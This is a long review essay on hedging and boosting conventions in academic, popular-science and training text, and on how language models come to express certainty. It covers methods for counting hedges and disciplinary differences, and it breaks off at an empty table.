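# Hedging Conventions in Training Text and How Language Models Express Certainty

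## What hedges and boosters do, and why a model might copy them

A hedge is a word or phrase that withholds full commitment to a statement, such as "may", "suggests" or "it seems". A booster is a word or phrase that stresses certainty, such as "clearly", "proves" or "definitely". Writers use both in every genre, or kind of text, but the conventions differ, so they can express quite different amounts of doubt about the same finding in a research article, a news story and a forum post. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous collections of text in all these genres. When a model writes that a drug "may" reduce pain, the word could reflect how sure the model is, or it could appear only because texts of that kind usually have a "may" at that point.

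Linguists classify hedges and boosters as epistemic modality, the language speakers use to express how likely or well supported they take a statement to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* defines it relative to a body of information. A statement is epistemically possible if the information does not rule it out, as when someone who has seen the forecast says "It might rain tomorrow". It is epistemically necessary if the information in some sense guarantees it, as when someone who cannot see Julie's car in the parking lot says "she must have gone home". Another encyclopedia entry, *Modality and Language*, distinguishes epistemic modality from deontic modality, the language of duty and permission. The "may" in "patients may leave after an hour" gives permission, so it is not a hedge.

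When a human author writes "might", readers can usually tell whose information the word refers to, but this is unclear when a language model writes it. The word could refer to the information in the training text, the information in the document the model was given, or nothing in particular.

A writer can report the same finding as "the mutation may weaken binding", "the mutation weakens binding" or "the mutation clearly weakens binding". The second version has no marker of certainty but already commits the writer fully to the claim, so leaving out a hedge is also a choice.

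### From fuzzy birds to hedged claims

The word "hedge" came into linguistics with a rather different meaning. *Hedges* (Lakoff, 1973) begins with experiments in which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider asked people to rank creatures by how well they matched the ideal of a bird. Robins came top, then eagles, then chickens, ducks and geese, then penguins and pelicans, with bats close to the bottom. Lakoff argued that if category membership comes in degrees, then so does truth, and "a penguin is a bird" is less true than "a robin is a bird". To make this exact, Lakoff used the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. On Lakoff's rough scale for American men, someone of 5 feet 7 inches is tall to degree 0.3 and someone of 5 feet 11 inches to degree 0.8.

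Hedges, on this account, are "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". They do this by changing the degree to which a word applies. Zadeh had proposed that "very" squares the degree, which would make the man of 5 feet 11 inches very tall to degree 0.64. Lakoff thought this was the right kind of rule but too simple, since a man can be definitely tall without being definitely very tall. "Sort of" raises the middle degrees and cuts off the highest, so a chicken is sort of a bird, but a robin is too clearly a bird to be called sort of one.

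Varttala (2001) points out in *Hedging in Scientifically Oriented Discourse* that it is harder to say what Lakoff meant by "less fuzzy." "Technically" and "strictly speaking" seem to be the best candidates, since they specify which criteria count. Lakoff's example was Richard Nixon, who was technically a Quaker but not, strictly speaking, one, because he met the definition without holding the views that go with it.

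Hedges of this kind don't express doubt. In Varttala's example, someone who says that whales are "more or less" mammals can be perfectly sure of the facts about whales. Lakoff's long list of hedges even includes "very" and "really", and it leaves out "may", "might", "probably" and "suggests". Lakoff reaches the sense that matters for scientific writing only near the end of the paper, crediting the linguist Robin Lakoff with noticing that "I suppose that Harry is coming" is a hedged assertion. That hedge weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim without making Harry's coming any less definite. Varttala describes how later linguists mostly took up this second sense, moving from the logic of categories to what hedges do between people.

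### Why scientists hedge

The account of scientific hedging to start from is by the applied linguist Ken Hyland. *Writing without conviction?* (1996), Hyland's study of 26 molecular biology articles, argues that hedges let authors state claims with precision, caution and deference to colleagues, and that readers can fully understand hedges only in their social and institutional setting. Hyland's *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005) sets out the reasoning at more length.

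The most obvious reason to hedge is to make a claim more accurate. A biologist who writes that X "may cause" Y, rather than "causes" Y, tells the reader that the link is an inference and not an established fact.

Hedges also protect writers if their claims turn out to be wrong. Researchers build reputations on the strongest claims their evidence allows, but those reputations suffer when others overturn the claims. Hyland points to phrasings such as "it seems that" and "the model implies that", which leave out the author, so the judgement appears to come from no one or from a research tool.

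Finally, hedges invite colleagues to judge a claim, whereas a flat assertion leaves them nothing to do but accept it. "We suggest that" presents the claim as one possible position and keeps the author within the level of self-assurance that the community considers decent. Hyland warns that these motives overlap and that a hedge often has no single motive. Hyland's definition of a hedge therefore covers both a lack of commitment to a statement and a wish not to express that commitment categorically, so a scientist who is entirely convinced can still write "may".

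In *Disciplines and Discourses*, Hyland observes that boosters such as "definitely" and "of course" express certainty but also mark solidarity with readers, because authors tend to stress what the group already shares. For *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge* (1998), Hyland combined interviews with a study of 56 articles from eight disciplines. The use of hedges and boosters varied widely by discipline, and Hyland traced the variation to each community's conventions.

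People outside science behave similarly. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review studies in which speakers hedged more when talking to a manager, teacher or parent, and when the consequences were serious. They also cite evidence that confident speakers lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in hedged statements declines less. This roughly fits the liability motive.

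Hedging is partly a social convention, but it also reports doubt. Textbooks contain fewer hedges than research articles, surely in part because they cover more settled matters. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found hedges close to universal in most fields but less so in two journals, possibly because formal mathematics leaves less to doubt. A reader can't tell from the word alone how much of a hedge is doubt and how much is convention. The word doesn't give a clear degree of doubt either. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, "possible" covers probabilities from 17% to 89%.

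Genuine and habitual hedges are hard to tell apart. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) distinguishes genuine epistemic markers, which ground a claim in identifiable evidence, from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but has no such grounding. In 225 argumentative texts, a third of them by language models, performed hesitancy was about twice as dense in the models' texts as in the human ones. But the prompt had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, so some of the difference may be due to that instruction. The classification also relies on wording. Modal verbs count as genuine markers, so a "may" that an author added purely out of habit would be classified as genuine.

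### What predicting the next word could teach

Training a language model has two broad phases. In pretraining, by far the larger phase, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and on human or automatic judgements.

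During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in the text. Training penalises the model more the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, usually by the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty doesn't depend on why the author chose a word, so a "may" that expresses doubt is treated the same as one added for politeness.

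Suppose a new drug lowers blood pressure, and a model is about to continue a sentence beginning "The drug". In one case the preceding text is the discussion section of a research article, and in the other it is a university textbook. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Next word after "The drug" | Discussion section | Textbook |
|---|---|---|
| may | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| appears | 0.12 | 0.01 |
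| lowers | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| clearly | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| any other word | 0.32 | 0.33 |

If the next word in the article is "may", the model with the left-hand numbers gets a penalty of 0.92 (using natural logarithms). A model that used the textbook numbers for the article would get 2.81. Over millions of articles, that difference pushes a model towards the habits of the genre. When the finished model writes a discussion section, choosing words according to these probabilities, it will put "may" after "The drug" in about 40 of 100 attempts. In a textbook it will do so in about 6, even though the drug and the evidence are the same.

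In the extreme case of pure imitation, the probability of "may" would depend only on the genre, not on the claim. One could test for this by replacing the drug with one supported by twenty large trials and checking whether the probability stays near 0.40.

However, models probably do more than imitate the style of a genre. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, and human hedges carry some information about doubt, so a model that learns which claims researchers consider shaky will predict their hedges better than one that looks only at the genre. Pretraining can therefore teach a real connection between hedges and evidence. But those hedges reflect the human authors' doubt, which may not match the model's own uncertainty. For example, the literature may treat a point cautiously while the model answers the same way every time.

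Some evidence suggests that models copy these habits from their training text. Ulmer and colleagues found that the most common markers in several public text collections also tended to be the most common in commercial models' answers. They could not determine whether the models had been trained on those collections.

### Expressed certainty, internal confidence and accuracy

Expressed certainty, internal confidence and accuracy need separate measurements, but discussions of "overconfident" models easily conflate them. Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds to its readers, internal confidence is how sure the model is by some measure other than its wording, and accuracy is whether the answer is right.

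To measure how much certainty a phrase expresses, one has to ask readers. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages for lower and upper bounds on how likely an AI model seemed to think its answer was correct, then fitted a probability distribution to the bounds for each phrase. The readings differed by language. For example, Japanese speakers took high-certainty phrases to express less confidence than other speakers did.

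Researchers can estimate a model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers, or by asking it the same question many times. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use repeated questions and count how many of the new answers contradict a given sentence. The confidence in that sentence is the share of new answers that don't contradict it, whether or not the sentence is correct. If 5 of 20 new answers contradict it, the confidence is 0.75.

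Expressed certainty, internal confidence and correctness can occur in any combination. A model that replies "the capital of Australia is clearly Sydney", and names Sydney in all 20 further attempts, has high expressed certainty, an internal confidence of 1 and a wrong answer. Another that writes "it may be Canberra" and names Canberra every time is right and internally confident but sounds unsure. Calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct, depends on which kind of confidence is measured. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training on instructions and example answers, worsened calibration for internal measures but improved it for confidence that models put into words or numbers. A claim that post-training harms calibration therefore needs to specify the measure.

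### Two questions and three explanations

One question is whether the genre norms in a model's training text shape its hedging. Another is whether framing, meaning the instructions and setting around a request, changes the model's hedging when its accuracy stays the same. If a model hedged more when told to write as a radiologist than as a columnist, and its answers were equally correct both times, that would be an effect of framing. This result alone would not show whether genre norms shape the model's hedging, because there are three rival explanations for why a model hedges where it does.

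If a model's hedging imitates genre, its frequency should vary with the kind of text, even for the same claim, and the base model should already show this pattern. If hedges instead express the model's own confidence, they should track its internal confidence within each genre, and changing the genre should make no difference when confidence is equal. If hedging reflects preferences instilled in post-training, it should differ between the base model and the assistant, probably in many genres at once. Ulmer and colleagues cite work suggesting that post-training reduces hedging, since reward models, which automatically score answers during that stage, give hedged statements lower scores.

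Existing results don't settle whether models hedge to report their confidence or to imitate the genres they were trained on. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets and found that the internal confidence behind a given marker varied from one dataset to the next, so even a single model's "perhaps" does not correspond to a fixed level of confidence. This is evidence against the idea that hedges simply report confidence. It is consistent with genre imitation, but the datasets also differed in difficulty and format, and the study was not designed to test where the markers came from.

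The explanations can also be true together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A new framing may change how confident the model is as well as how it writes, even if its accuracy stays the same. Chatbot answers have also become something like a genre of their own, whose conventions models learn in post-training.

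## How to count hedges and boosters in a text

The simplest way to measure hedging is to search a text for words from a list of hedges. This takes almost no effort but makes mistakes, and researchers developed more laborious methods largely to fix them.

### Word lists

Hyland compiled a list of 320 search items for the 240 research articles in *Disciplines and Discourses*, drawing on earlier research, grammars of English, and the most frequent words in the articles themselves. The items covered hedges, boosters, attitude markers, first-person pronouns and ways of addressing the reader. A program found every occurrence in the 1.4 million words. Hyland then examined each one in context to confirm that it served its listed function, and a colleague independently checked a sample.

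Hyland gives the results per 1,000 words because the articles differ so much in length. The 30 physics articles total 97,300 words and the 30 sociology articles total 224,500. If both groups hedged once every 100 words, the sociology articles would contain 2,245 hedges and the physics articles 973, and a raw count would make sociology look more than twice as cautious.

Checking by hand matters because most common hedges and boosters have other uses. "May" can give permission or name a month. "Could" expresses doubt in "this could be an artefact" but ability in "patients could walk". "So" adds emphasis in "so obvious", but more often it joins two clauses.

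In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), two language models and a group of paid human participants chatted with quiz takers and tried to talk them into particular answers. The researchers counted hedges and boosters in about 10,000 chats without looking at context. Their list of 15 boosters included "so", "right", "too", "much" and "well". The booster results were inconsistent, and the researchers suspected this was because these five words have so many other uses.

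A word list can miscount badly, as one of the published chats shows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, arguing for New Zealand, wrote "that's definitely the right answer here". The search counts "right" as a booster, though here it only means "correct". It misses "definitely", which is on neither the booster list nor a separate list of "maximizers" such as "totally", even though the paper's discussion gives "definitely" as an example of a maximizer. Both lists came from a study of amplifiers, words that raise the degree of something, as in "very tired", which is different from stressing certainty. "Largely" is on both the hedge list and the booster list, so it counts as both.

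In a short text, a single word can also change the rate a lot. The average human chat in this study had 14 words and the average Claude chat had 70, so one "maybe" comes to about 70 hedges per 1,000 words in the human chat and 14 in the Claude chat. Adding up the hits and the words of many texts before dividing is safer.

For a corpus as large as 10,000 chats, a researcher can read a random sample of the hits for each word instead of all of them. If 60 of 100 sampled uses of "could" express doubt, multiplying the total number of hits for "could" by 0.6 gives a reasonable estimate of how many are hedges. Each genre and each writer, human or model, needs a separate sample, because otherwise a difference in false hits can look like a difference in hedging. For example, "may" often expresses permission in instruction manuals, so a correction based on research articles would make the manuals look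 more cautious than they are.

Counts also depend on how researchers choose the texts. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words in sentences from radiology reports and 1.54 in scientific findings. But they had kept only reports with at least one marker in the findings section, and took half of the radiology sentences from a set that an automatic scorer had labelled uncertain. So 4.84 is probably well above the normal rate for radiology.

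### A worked count

Here is an invented passage of exactly 50 words:

> Recruitment began in May. Patients may withdraw at any time, and all could walk unaided. Each rated pain in the right knee twice, so we averaged scores. Pain clearly fell in the treated group. This suggests that the drug may help. We do not know whether the effect will last.

The first row of the table shows the results of a case-insensitive search using the lists that Liu and colleagues published. The other rows show corrections made by hand.

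| | Hedges | Per 1,000 words | Boosters | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words on the lists | May, may, could, suggests, may | 100 | right, so | 40 |
| False hits removed | suggests, may | 40 | none | 0 |
| Missed words added | suggests, may | 40 | clearly | 20 |

The month, the permission to withdraw and the ability to walk are not hedges, so only two of the original five remain. Neither of the original boosters counts, but a reader would add "clearly" as one. Fifty words are far too few for a stable rate, since counting one word more or less changes it by 20 per 1,000 words. Hyland's average for research articles was 14.5 hedges per 1,000 words.

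Even the corrected count is misleading. "Suggests" and "may" both hedge the single claim that the drug helps, so two hedges don't mean two doubtful claims. And the last sentence is the most uncertain in the passage but contains no word from the lists.

### Marking what a hedge applies to

Annotated corpora, collections of text in which people have marked the features of interest, can solve the problem of several hedges on one claim. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) describes one made from medical and biological texts. Two linguists independently marked each cue (a word that signals speculation or negation) and its scope (the part of the sentence it applies to). A chief linguist, who was also responsible for the guidelines, settled their disagreements. In "the mutation may weaken binding but does not affect folding", the scope of "may" includes "weaken binding"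 but not "does not affect folding". Once the scopes are marked, researchers can calculate what share of a text's claims are hedged, which they can't do from a count of hedge words alone.

This is slow work, and the corpus is small by the standards of language models. *Negated bio-events*, a later paper on negation in biomedical text, gives its size as 6,383 sentences from clinical reports, 2,670 from articles and 11,871 from abstracts. Marking scopes in millions of sentences requires a program. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) reports on a competition to build programs that detect cues and their scopes. The practical aim was to ensure that software collecting facts from papers did not record speculation as fact. According to the University of Szeged's *CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* page, 23 teams took part. Of these, 22 submitted results for biological papers and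 16 for Wikipedia, but only 13 attempted the scopes.

A program trained this way learns the definitions used by whoever marked its training data, and these vary even within biology. *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2011) compares BioScope with another large corpus, Genia Event. For "protein A may activate gene B", a BioScope annotator marks the word "may" and the words it governs, while a Genia annotator marks the activation as an uncertain event. Counts of "uncertain statements" from the two corpora are therefore not directly comparable.

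The program also learns cues from one domain, and other domains use different ones. To find hedged sentences in radiology reports, Belem and colleagues needed a list with phrases such as "cannot exclude", "suspicious for" and "most consistent with". A program trained only on biology abstracts will probably have seen few of these. The same word can also serve a different purpose in another domain. Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell (2023), in *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?*, studied teenagers who tutored each other in algebra. A tutor who says "could" instead of "should" is softening an instruction and may have no doubt about the algebra. Their definition of a hedge also includes apologies, as in "I'm sorry but you have to do your homework". A detector that does well on tutoring would therefore find the wrong things in a research article, and one that does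 well on research articles is just as likely to find the wrong things in tutoring.

### Scoring whole sentences

A trained scorer assigns a number to how certain a whole sentence sounds, so it can respond to wording that isn't on any list. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, built one for scientific findings. Annotators used a six-point scale to rate how certain 1,551 findings from abstracts and news reports sounded. Pei and Jurgens then trained SciBERT, a small language model pretrained on scientific papers, to predict the average rating.

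The number of hedges in a finding correlated with its rated certainty at a strength of 0.55, so it accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the ratings. Even this may overstate how well hedge counts predict certainty, because Pei and Jurgens picked their first 1,000 findings so that half contained at least one hedge.

They also trained a simple statistical model to predict the ratings from hedge words alone. Its predictions for findings outside its training data did not correlate with the ratings (−0.02). They attribute this mainly to how few of those findings contained a hedge. A similar model that used every word reached a correlation of 0.55, and SciBERT reached 0.63. They give an example that a hedge count would miss: "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" sounds very uncertain but contains no hedges.

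Hedges also differ in what they make uncertain. Annotators marked six aspects of each finding: numbers, extent, probability, conditions, recommendations, and how the authors framed the finding ("we suspect" or "we conclude"). Doubt about probability or recommendations was associated with much lower overall certainty, while doubt about numbers or extent made little difference. So the "approximately" in "approximately 250 people took part" hedges the count but barely affects how certain the finding sounds.

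In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) present a newer scorer for chatbot answers. They asked online workers to rate how confident 10,000 sentences written by four models sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their scorer had a mean squared error of 50.68, or a typical error of about 7 points. GPT-5, when simply asked for a score, had a mean squared error of 183.23, or a typical error of about 14 points.

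That is a good result, but they had first discarded about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings, mostly because those ratings differed too much from the ones careful raters gave to sentences of the same intended confidence. The error therefore measures agreement with the remaining ratings, and ordinary readers would vary far more. Only 64 of the more than 1,600 sentences in the final test set were at the high-confidence level, so the result provides little evidence about boosters.

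The older scorers fail on boosters. Belem and colleagues had two language models make small edits to 400 scientific findings to produce a less certain and a more certain version of each. They then scored all of them with the models of Pei and Jurgens and a later model of the same type by Wuehrl and colleagues. On a scale from −2 to 2, the Wuehrl model's scores typically fell by 1.03 for the less certain versions but rose by only 0.04 for the more certain ones.

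The reason seems to be that ordinary scientific sentences already score close to the maximum. One of Pei and Jurgens's models gave a sentence with "suggested" a certainty score of 0.997 out of 1, and changing the word to "strongly support" raised the score only to 0.999. Researchers who relied on such a scorer might notice a model adding "may" but miss it adding "clearly".

### Comparing two versions of a claim

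Belem and colleagues avoid this ceiling by showing both versions of a text to a language model and asking which one presents its main finding more confidently. They used this method to study rewriting and found that most models raise the certainty of a text more often than they lower it.

Their judge is gpt-5.4-mini. It receives two worked examples and the texts labelled "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is the original. It writes out its reasoning, then picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". Because models tend to favour one position, the researchers ask again with the texts swapped. They keep the milder answer if the two differ only in strength, and treat the pair as a tie if the answers contradict each other. In one news-writing test, the answers contradicted each other in 10% to 18% of pairs, depending on which model had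 written the text.

They tried an earlier version, with only three possible answers, on the edited findings. It identified the direction correctly in 99 of 100 pairs with lowered certainty and 91 of 100 with raised certainty. But in 100 pairs that were meant to be equal, it found a difference in 13 and gave contradictory answers in 25. The 13 are something like a false-alarm rate, so when a study reports that a small percentage of texts changed in certainty, those changes may be false alarms.

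This seems to work because of the comparison itself. When Belem and colleagues asked a smaller model to score each text separately, the typical difference between the original and edited versions was about zero. This fits the results of Tao and colleagues, whose trained scorer easily beat GPT-5 at scoring sentences one at a time.

The more important test was against people. Belem and colleagues recruited 138 US adults with at least an undergraduate degree and kept 129 after quality checks. Each compared 20 of 240 pairs, which gives about 11 judgements per pair. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was low even though participants had to choose the majority's answer in at least four of five practice pairs before they could begin.

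They then used a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) to measure how well each person's answers matched the average of everyone else's. The average person reached 0.34 and the judge 0.47. The judge also beat the Wuehrl scorer by about 0.16. So the judge is a better guide to the general view than one randomly chosen person, though 0.47 is a modest correlation. The test covered only pairs that make the same claim, and the researchers say any other use would need its own validation.

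### Choosing a method

A word list with hand-checked samples is still the best way to find out which words a model uses and how often. It is also the only one of these methods that produces something one can look up in a training corpus. Scope annotation is worth the effort when the question is how many claims a text hedges. A trained scorer suits large collections of unrelated sentences, provided they resemble its training data and boosters don't matter much. Pairwise judgement is probably the most sensitive method for comparing two versions of one claim, such as an original and its paraphrase, or the same answer written for two audiences.

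All of these methods depend on human judgements of certainty, and people agree on those only under some conditions. Pei and Jurgens's annotators reached an alpha of 0.67, but only after an hour of training and several rounds of practice and discussion. Two trained annotators in the tutoring study exceeded 0.7 on the simpler question of whether a turn contained a hedge. Training makes labels consistent, but untrained readers may not hear the same degree of doubt. Agreement also depends on how much the certainty differs. When three of the researchers on the Belem study labelled edited pairs, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, a similar scale) was about 0.74 where the certainty had changed and 0.22 where it was meant to be the same.

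Averaging several people's judgements makes them more reliable. If one person's judgement has a reliability of 0.25, the standard formula gives the average of 11 people a reliability of almost 0.8. Differences between large groups of texts can therefore be trustworthy even when the score of any single sentence is not. But where readers really disagree about which of two sentences sounds surer, there is no correct answer for a scorer or a judge to find. Word counts only partly avoid this problem, because someone still has to decide whether a particular "could" expresses doubt. A count of hedges also measures how certain a text sounds only if readers respond to those hedges.

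## How certainty norms differ across disciplines, paper sections and genres

The most useful baseline for human writing is still Hyland's count, which covers 30 research articles from each of eight disciplines. The articles averaged 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per 1,000 words. Both rates varied a lot by discipline, and marketing articles had more than twice as many hedges per 1,000 words as mechanical engineering articles.

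Takimoto (2015), in *A Corpus-Based Analysis of Hedges and Boosters in English Academic Articles*, made a similar count in 56 articles by native English speakers, seven from each of eight disciplines. Seven of the disciplines match Hyland's if linguistics and applied linguistics are treated as the same, and the eighth is chemistry instead of Hyland's biology. The table gives both sets of results per 1,000 words.

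| Discipline | Hedges, Hyland | Hedges, Takimoto | Boosters, Hyland | Boosters, Takimoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 | 26.0 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 40.4 | 9.7 | 28.8 |
| Linguistics | 18.0 | 23.5 | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| Sociology | 14.7 | 25.6 | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| Biology | 13.6 | – | 3.9 | – |
| Chemistry | – | 16.8 | – | 7.3 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 21.2 | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| Electrical engineering | 9.6 | 13.8 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
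| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 17.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

Linguists call the first four disciplines "soft" fields and the others "hard" fields. In both studies, every soft field has a higher rate of hedging than every hard field. With the words in each group pooled, Hyland's soft fields have 17.8 hedges per 1,000 words and the hard fields have 10.5, a ratio of about 1.7. Takimoto's figures are 28.4 and 17.7, a ratio of 1.6.

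Hyland and Takimoto also report differences between fields that are larger than their per-word figures support. Hyland writes that soft fields use about two and a half times as many hedges and boosters as hard fields, but the table in the same chapter gives a ratio of about 1.7. Takimoto reports 5.3 times as many in philosophy as in electrical engineering, but this compares raw counts, and the philosophy articles contain far more words. Per 1,000 words, the ratio is about 3.

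The two studies agree much more on how disciplines rank than on how often each one hedges. Physicists hedge 9.6 times per 1,000 words in one study and 21.2 times in the other, a bigger difference than either study finds between soft and hard fields. Much of this difference is probably due to the word lists. Takimoto counts "theory" and "consider" as hedges, and "evidence" and "truth" as boosters. A native speaker checked every hit, but a philosopher who writes "theory" or "truth" may just be naming the topic. "Truth" accounts for 291 of Takimoto's boosters. If nearly all of them came from the philosophy articles, they would make up about a fifth of that field's boosters.

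### Weaker evidence or different readers?

Soft fields may hedge more because their evidence is weaker. Hyland notes that researchers in these fields control fewer variables, get more varied results and have fewer agreed grounds for accepting a claim. Varttala counted hedges in research articles on economics, medicine and technology, found the most in economics, and asked the writers why they had hedged. The economists gave reasons similar to Hyland's. One replied that theories in social science are often imprecise. Another called the state of knowledge in economics "abysmal" and thought that economists should make this clear when they write.

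The other explanation is that writers in soft fields address their readers differently. According to Hyland, readers in the hard sciences often work on the same problems as the author and can judge the methods for themselves. A philosopher or sociologist has to do more in the text to win readers over, such as acknowledging other views and showing personal commitment.

Booster counts help separate these explanations. If weak evidence were the only reason soft fields hedge more, they should also boost less, but both Hyland and Takimoto found that they boost more. A sociologist told Hyland that "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say", while a physicist preferred to tie decisions closely to the results. Scientists in hard fields still express doubt, but they tend to attach it to things, as in "The deviations at high frequencies may have been caused by the noise measurements",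 rather than to themselves, as in the sociologist's "I think this would be a mistake".

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the booster result depends on which words count as boosters. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, counted more boosters in physics and mechanical engineering than in education and history. Their list includes superlatives such as "most", "best" and "largest", which may partly explain the difference.

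Comparisons between languages are better evidence of convention, since they can hold the field constant. Yang and Guo cite a 2021 study by Mur-Dueñas that found significantly more hedges in English business management articles than in Spanish ones. Stronger evidence in the Spanish articles seems an unlikely explanation. Authors' backgrounds seem to matter within one language too. *The Construction of Knowledge Claims in Three Disciplines* compares 90 articles written in English by Arab and Anglophone authors in journalism, law and political science, and reports significant differences between the two groups' hedging in the results and discussion sections. The articles in such studies can still differ in topic and method. But I would be surprised if those differences explained everything, so convention probably accounts for some of the gap between disciplines as well.

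Other features of language can also distinguish disciplines, and may do so better than hedges. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra, in *Do Formal Stance Strategies Reveal Disciplinary Variation in Professional Scientific Writing?*, counted nine kinds of expression in about 1.6 million words of articles from 2016 to 2020. They built a statistical model to predict whether an article came from a hard or a soft field, then removed the features that added nothing to the prediction, including hedges and boosters. The five that remained were stance adverbs, attitude words such as "important", and three kinds of clause, which depend on an adjective, a noun or a verb, as in "it is apparent that". Using only these five features, a clustering program correctly sorted all eight disciplines into hard and soft.

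The fields may still hedge differently. The adverbs include "possibly" and "probably", which most other researchers count as hedges, so the separate category of hedges may have been partly redundant. The result is a reason to look at grammar and word choice as well as totals when making comparisons with language models.

### Where in the article the hedges are

The disciplinary averages hide large differences within a single article. Varttala divided the articles into their usual sections and found these numbers of hedges per 1,000 words:

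| Section | Economics | Medicine | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 26.0 | 20.1 | 21.9 |
| Introduction | 32.5 | 26.9 | 23.5 |
| Methods | 23.4 | 15.0 | 21.2 |
| Results | 31.9 | 14.8 | 22.2 |
| Discussion | 36.1 | 34.9 | 26.5 |

The discussion has the most hedges in all three fields. In medicine, it has more than twice as many as the methods or results, and it contains 46% of the hedges but only 29% of the words. This makes sense because a medical discussion interprets the findings and considers their limits and implications, while the methods section mostly lists what the researchers did.

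Hedging varies much less between sections in technology articles, partly because the sections serve different purposes there. Results sections in economics and technology often contain interpretation that would appear in the discussion section of a medical article. In the seven technology articles that Varttala could divide this way, the results sections totalled over 22,000 words and the discussions only about 4,000. Readers therefore need to know the field as well as the section to judge how much hedging to expect.

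Earlier studies support the high rate in discussions. Varttala cites Salager-Meyer's 1994 study of medical articles and Hyland's work on biology, which both found the most hedges in the discussion and the fewest in the methods. Their findings for results sections differ from Varttala's. In the articles Salager-Meyer studied, the results were the second most hedged section, with hedges making up about 3.3% of the words. In Varttala's medical articles, the results were the least hedged section, at about 1.5%.

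Disciplines with similar hedge totals can also use different kinds of hedge. In the technology methods sections, more than half of the hedges belonged to categories that mostly concern quantity, frequency or degree, such as "approximately" and "typically". In economics, about a quarter did. One technology author explained that any equation describing the real world is an approximation. This caution differs from an economist's doubt about whether the chosen method suits the question, but both count equally as hedges.

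### Popular science and speech

Many linguists have assumed that hedges disappear when science reaches the public. Varttala describes work by Jeanne Fahnestock, who found that statements from research articles lost their hedges in popular versions. Varttala also cites Dubois's argument that newspaper journalists treat a scientific result like any other news event, as something that has definitely happened, and so may turn it into a fact without meaning to.

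Varttala's own counts, however, show more hedging in popular articles than in research articles in medicine and technology. Medical articles in *Scientific American*, a magazine in which scientists write for the general public, had 38.5 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 22.1 in medical research articles. In technology the figures were 30.9 and 21.9. In economics the magazine articles had slightly fewer hedges than the research articles, 28.1 against 30.7.

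Part of the increase comes from rounding. A research article in the study gives six-month death rates of 19.4% for men and 12.2% for women, while a magazine article reports that the twins of people with a certain disease acquire it "only about 50 percent of the time". Here "about" has little to do with doubt, since readers don't need a more precise figure. In medicine, adverbs and a mixed category containing many such expressions of quantity account for about three quarters of the difference.

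But rounding can't explain all of it. In both medicine and technology, modal verbs such as "may" and "could" were also about twice as common in the magazine as in the research articles. Varttala suggests that authors may be careful not to raise false hopes or fears about health, or may want to protect themselves in case a prediction fails. Verbs such as "suggest", though, were less common in the magazine in all three fields. So popular articles seem to differ from research articles in the kinds of hedges they use as well as the number.

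Fahnestock and Varttala can both be right. An article may state its main finding without the original "may" and still contain many hedges elsewhere, for instance in predictions about future treatments. Comparing single statements would miss those other hedges, while a hedge count for the whole article would miss the change to the main claim. Varttala originally planned to pair each magazine article with a research article on a similar topic, but this proved impossible, so some of the difference may come from the topics. *Scientific American* is also not a newspaper. Varttala notes that its editors may revise the scientists' wording heavily, and one author confirmed that the editors wrote some of the published phrases.

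The difference between hard and soft fields may even reverse in speech. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra cite a study by Hyland and Zou in which doctoral students in the hard sciences used more expressions of stance, mostly hedges and boosters, in their presentations than those in the social sciences did. If this holds up, the claim that physicists hedge less applies to their articles and not necessarily to their talks, and a model that had learned the norm properly would have to distinguish the two.

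None of these corpora contains radiology reports, court judgments, encyclopedia entries or forum posts. Their figures can't be assumed to hold for those genres, since the figures differ so much between medical articles and magazine articles on medicine.

### Sixty years of change

Conventions also change over time. Yang and Guo compared 240 articles from 1960, 1990 and 2020, with 20 articles for each discipline and year. They checked every hit in context, and left out abstracts. Converted to rates per 1,000 words, their results are:

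| Discipline | Hedges 1960 | Hedges 1990 | Hedges 2020 | Boosters 1960 | Boosters 1990 | Boosters 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
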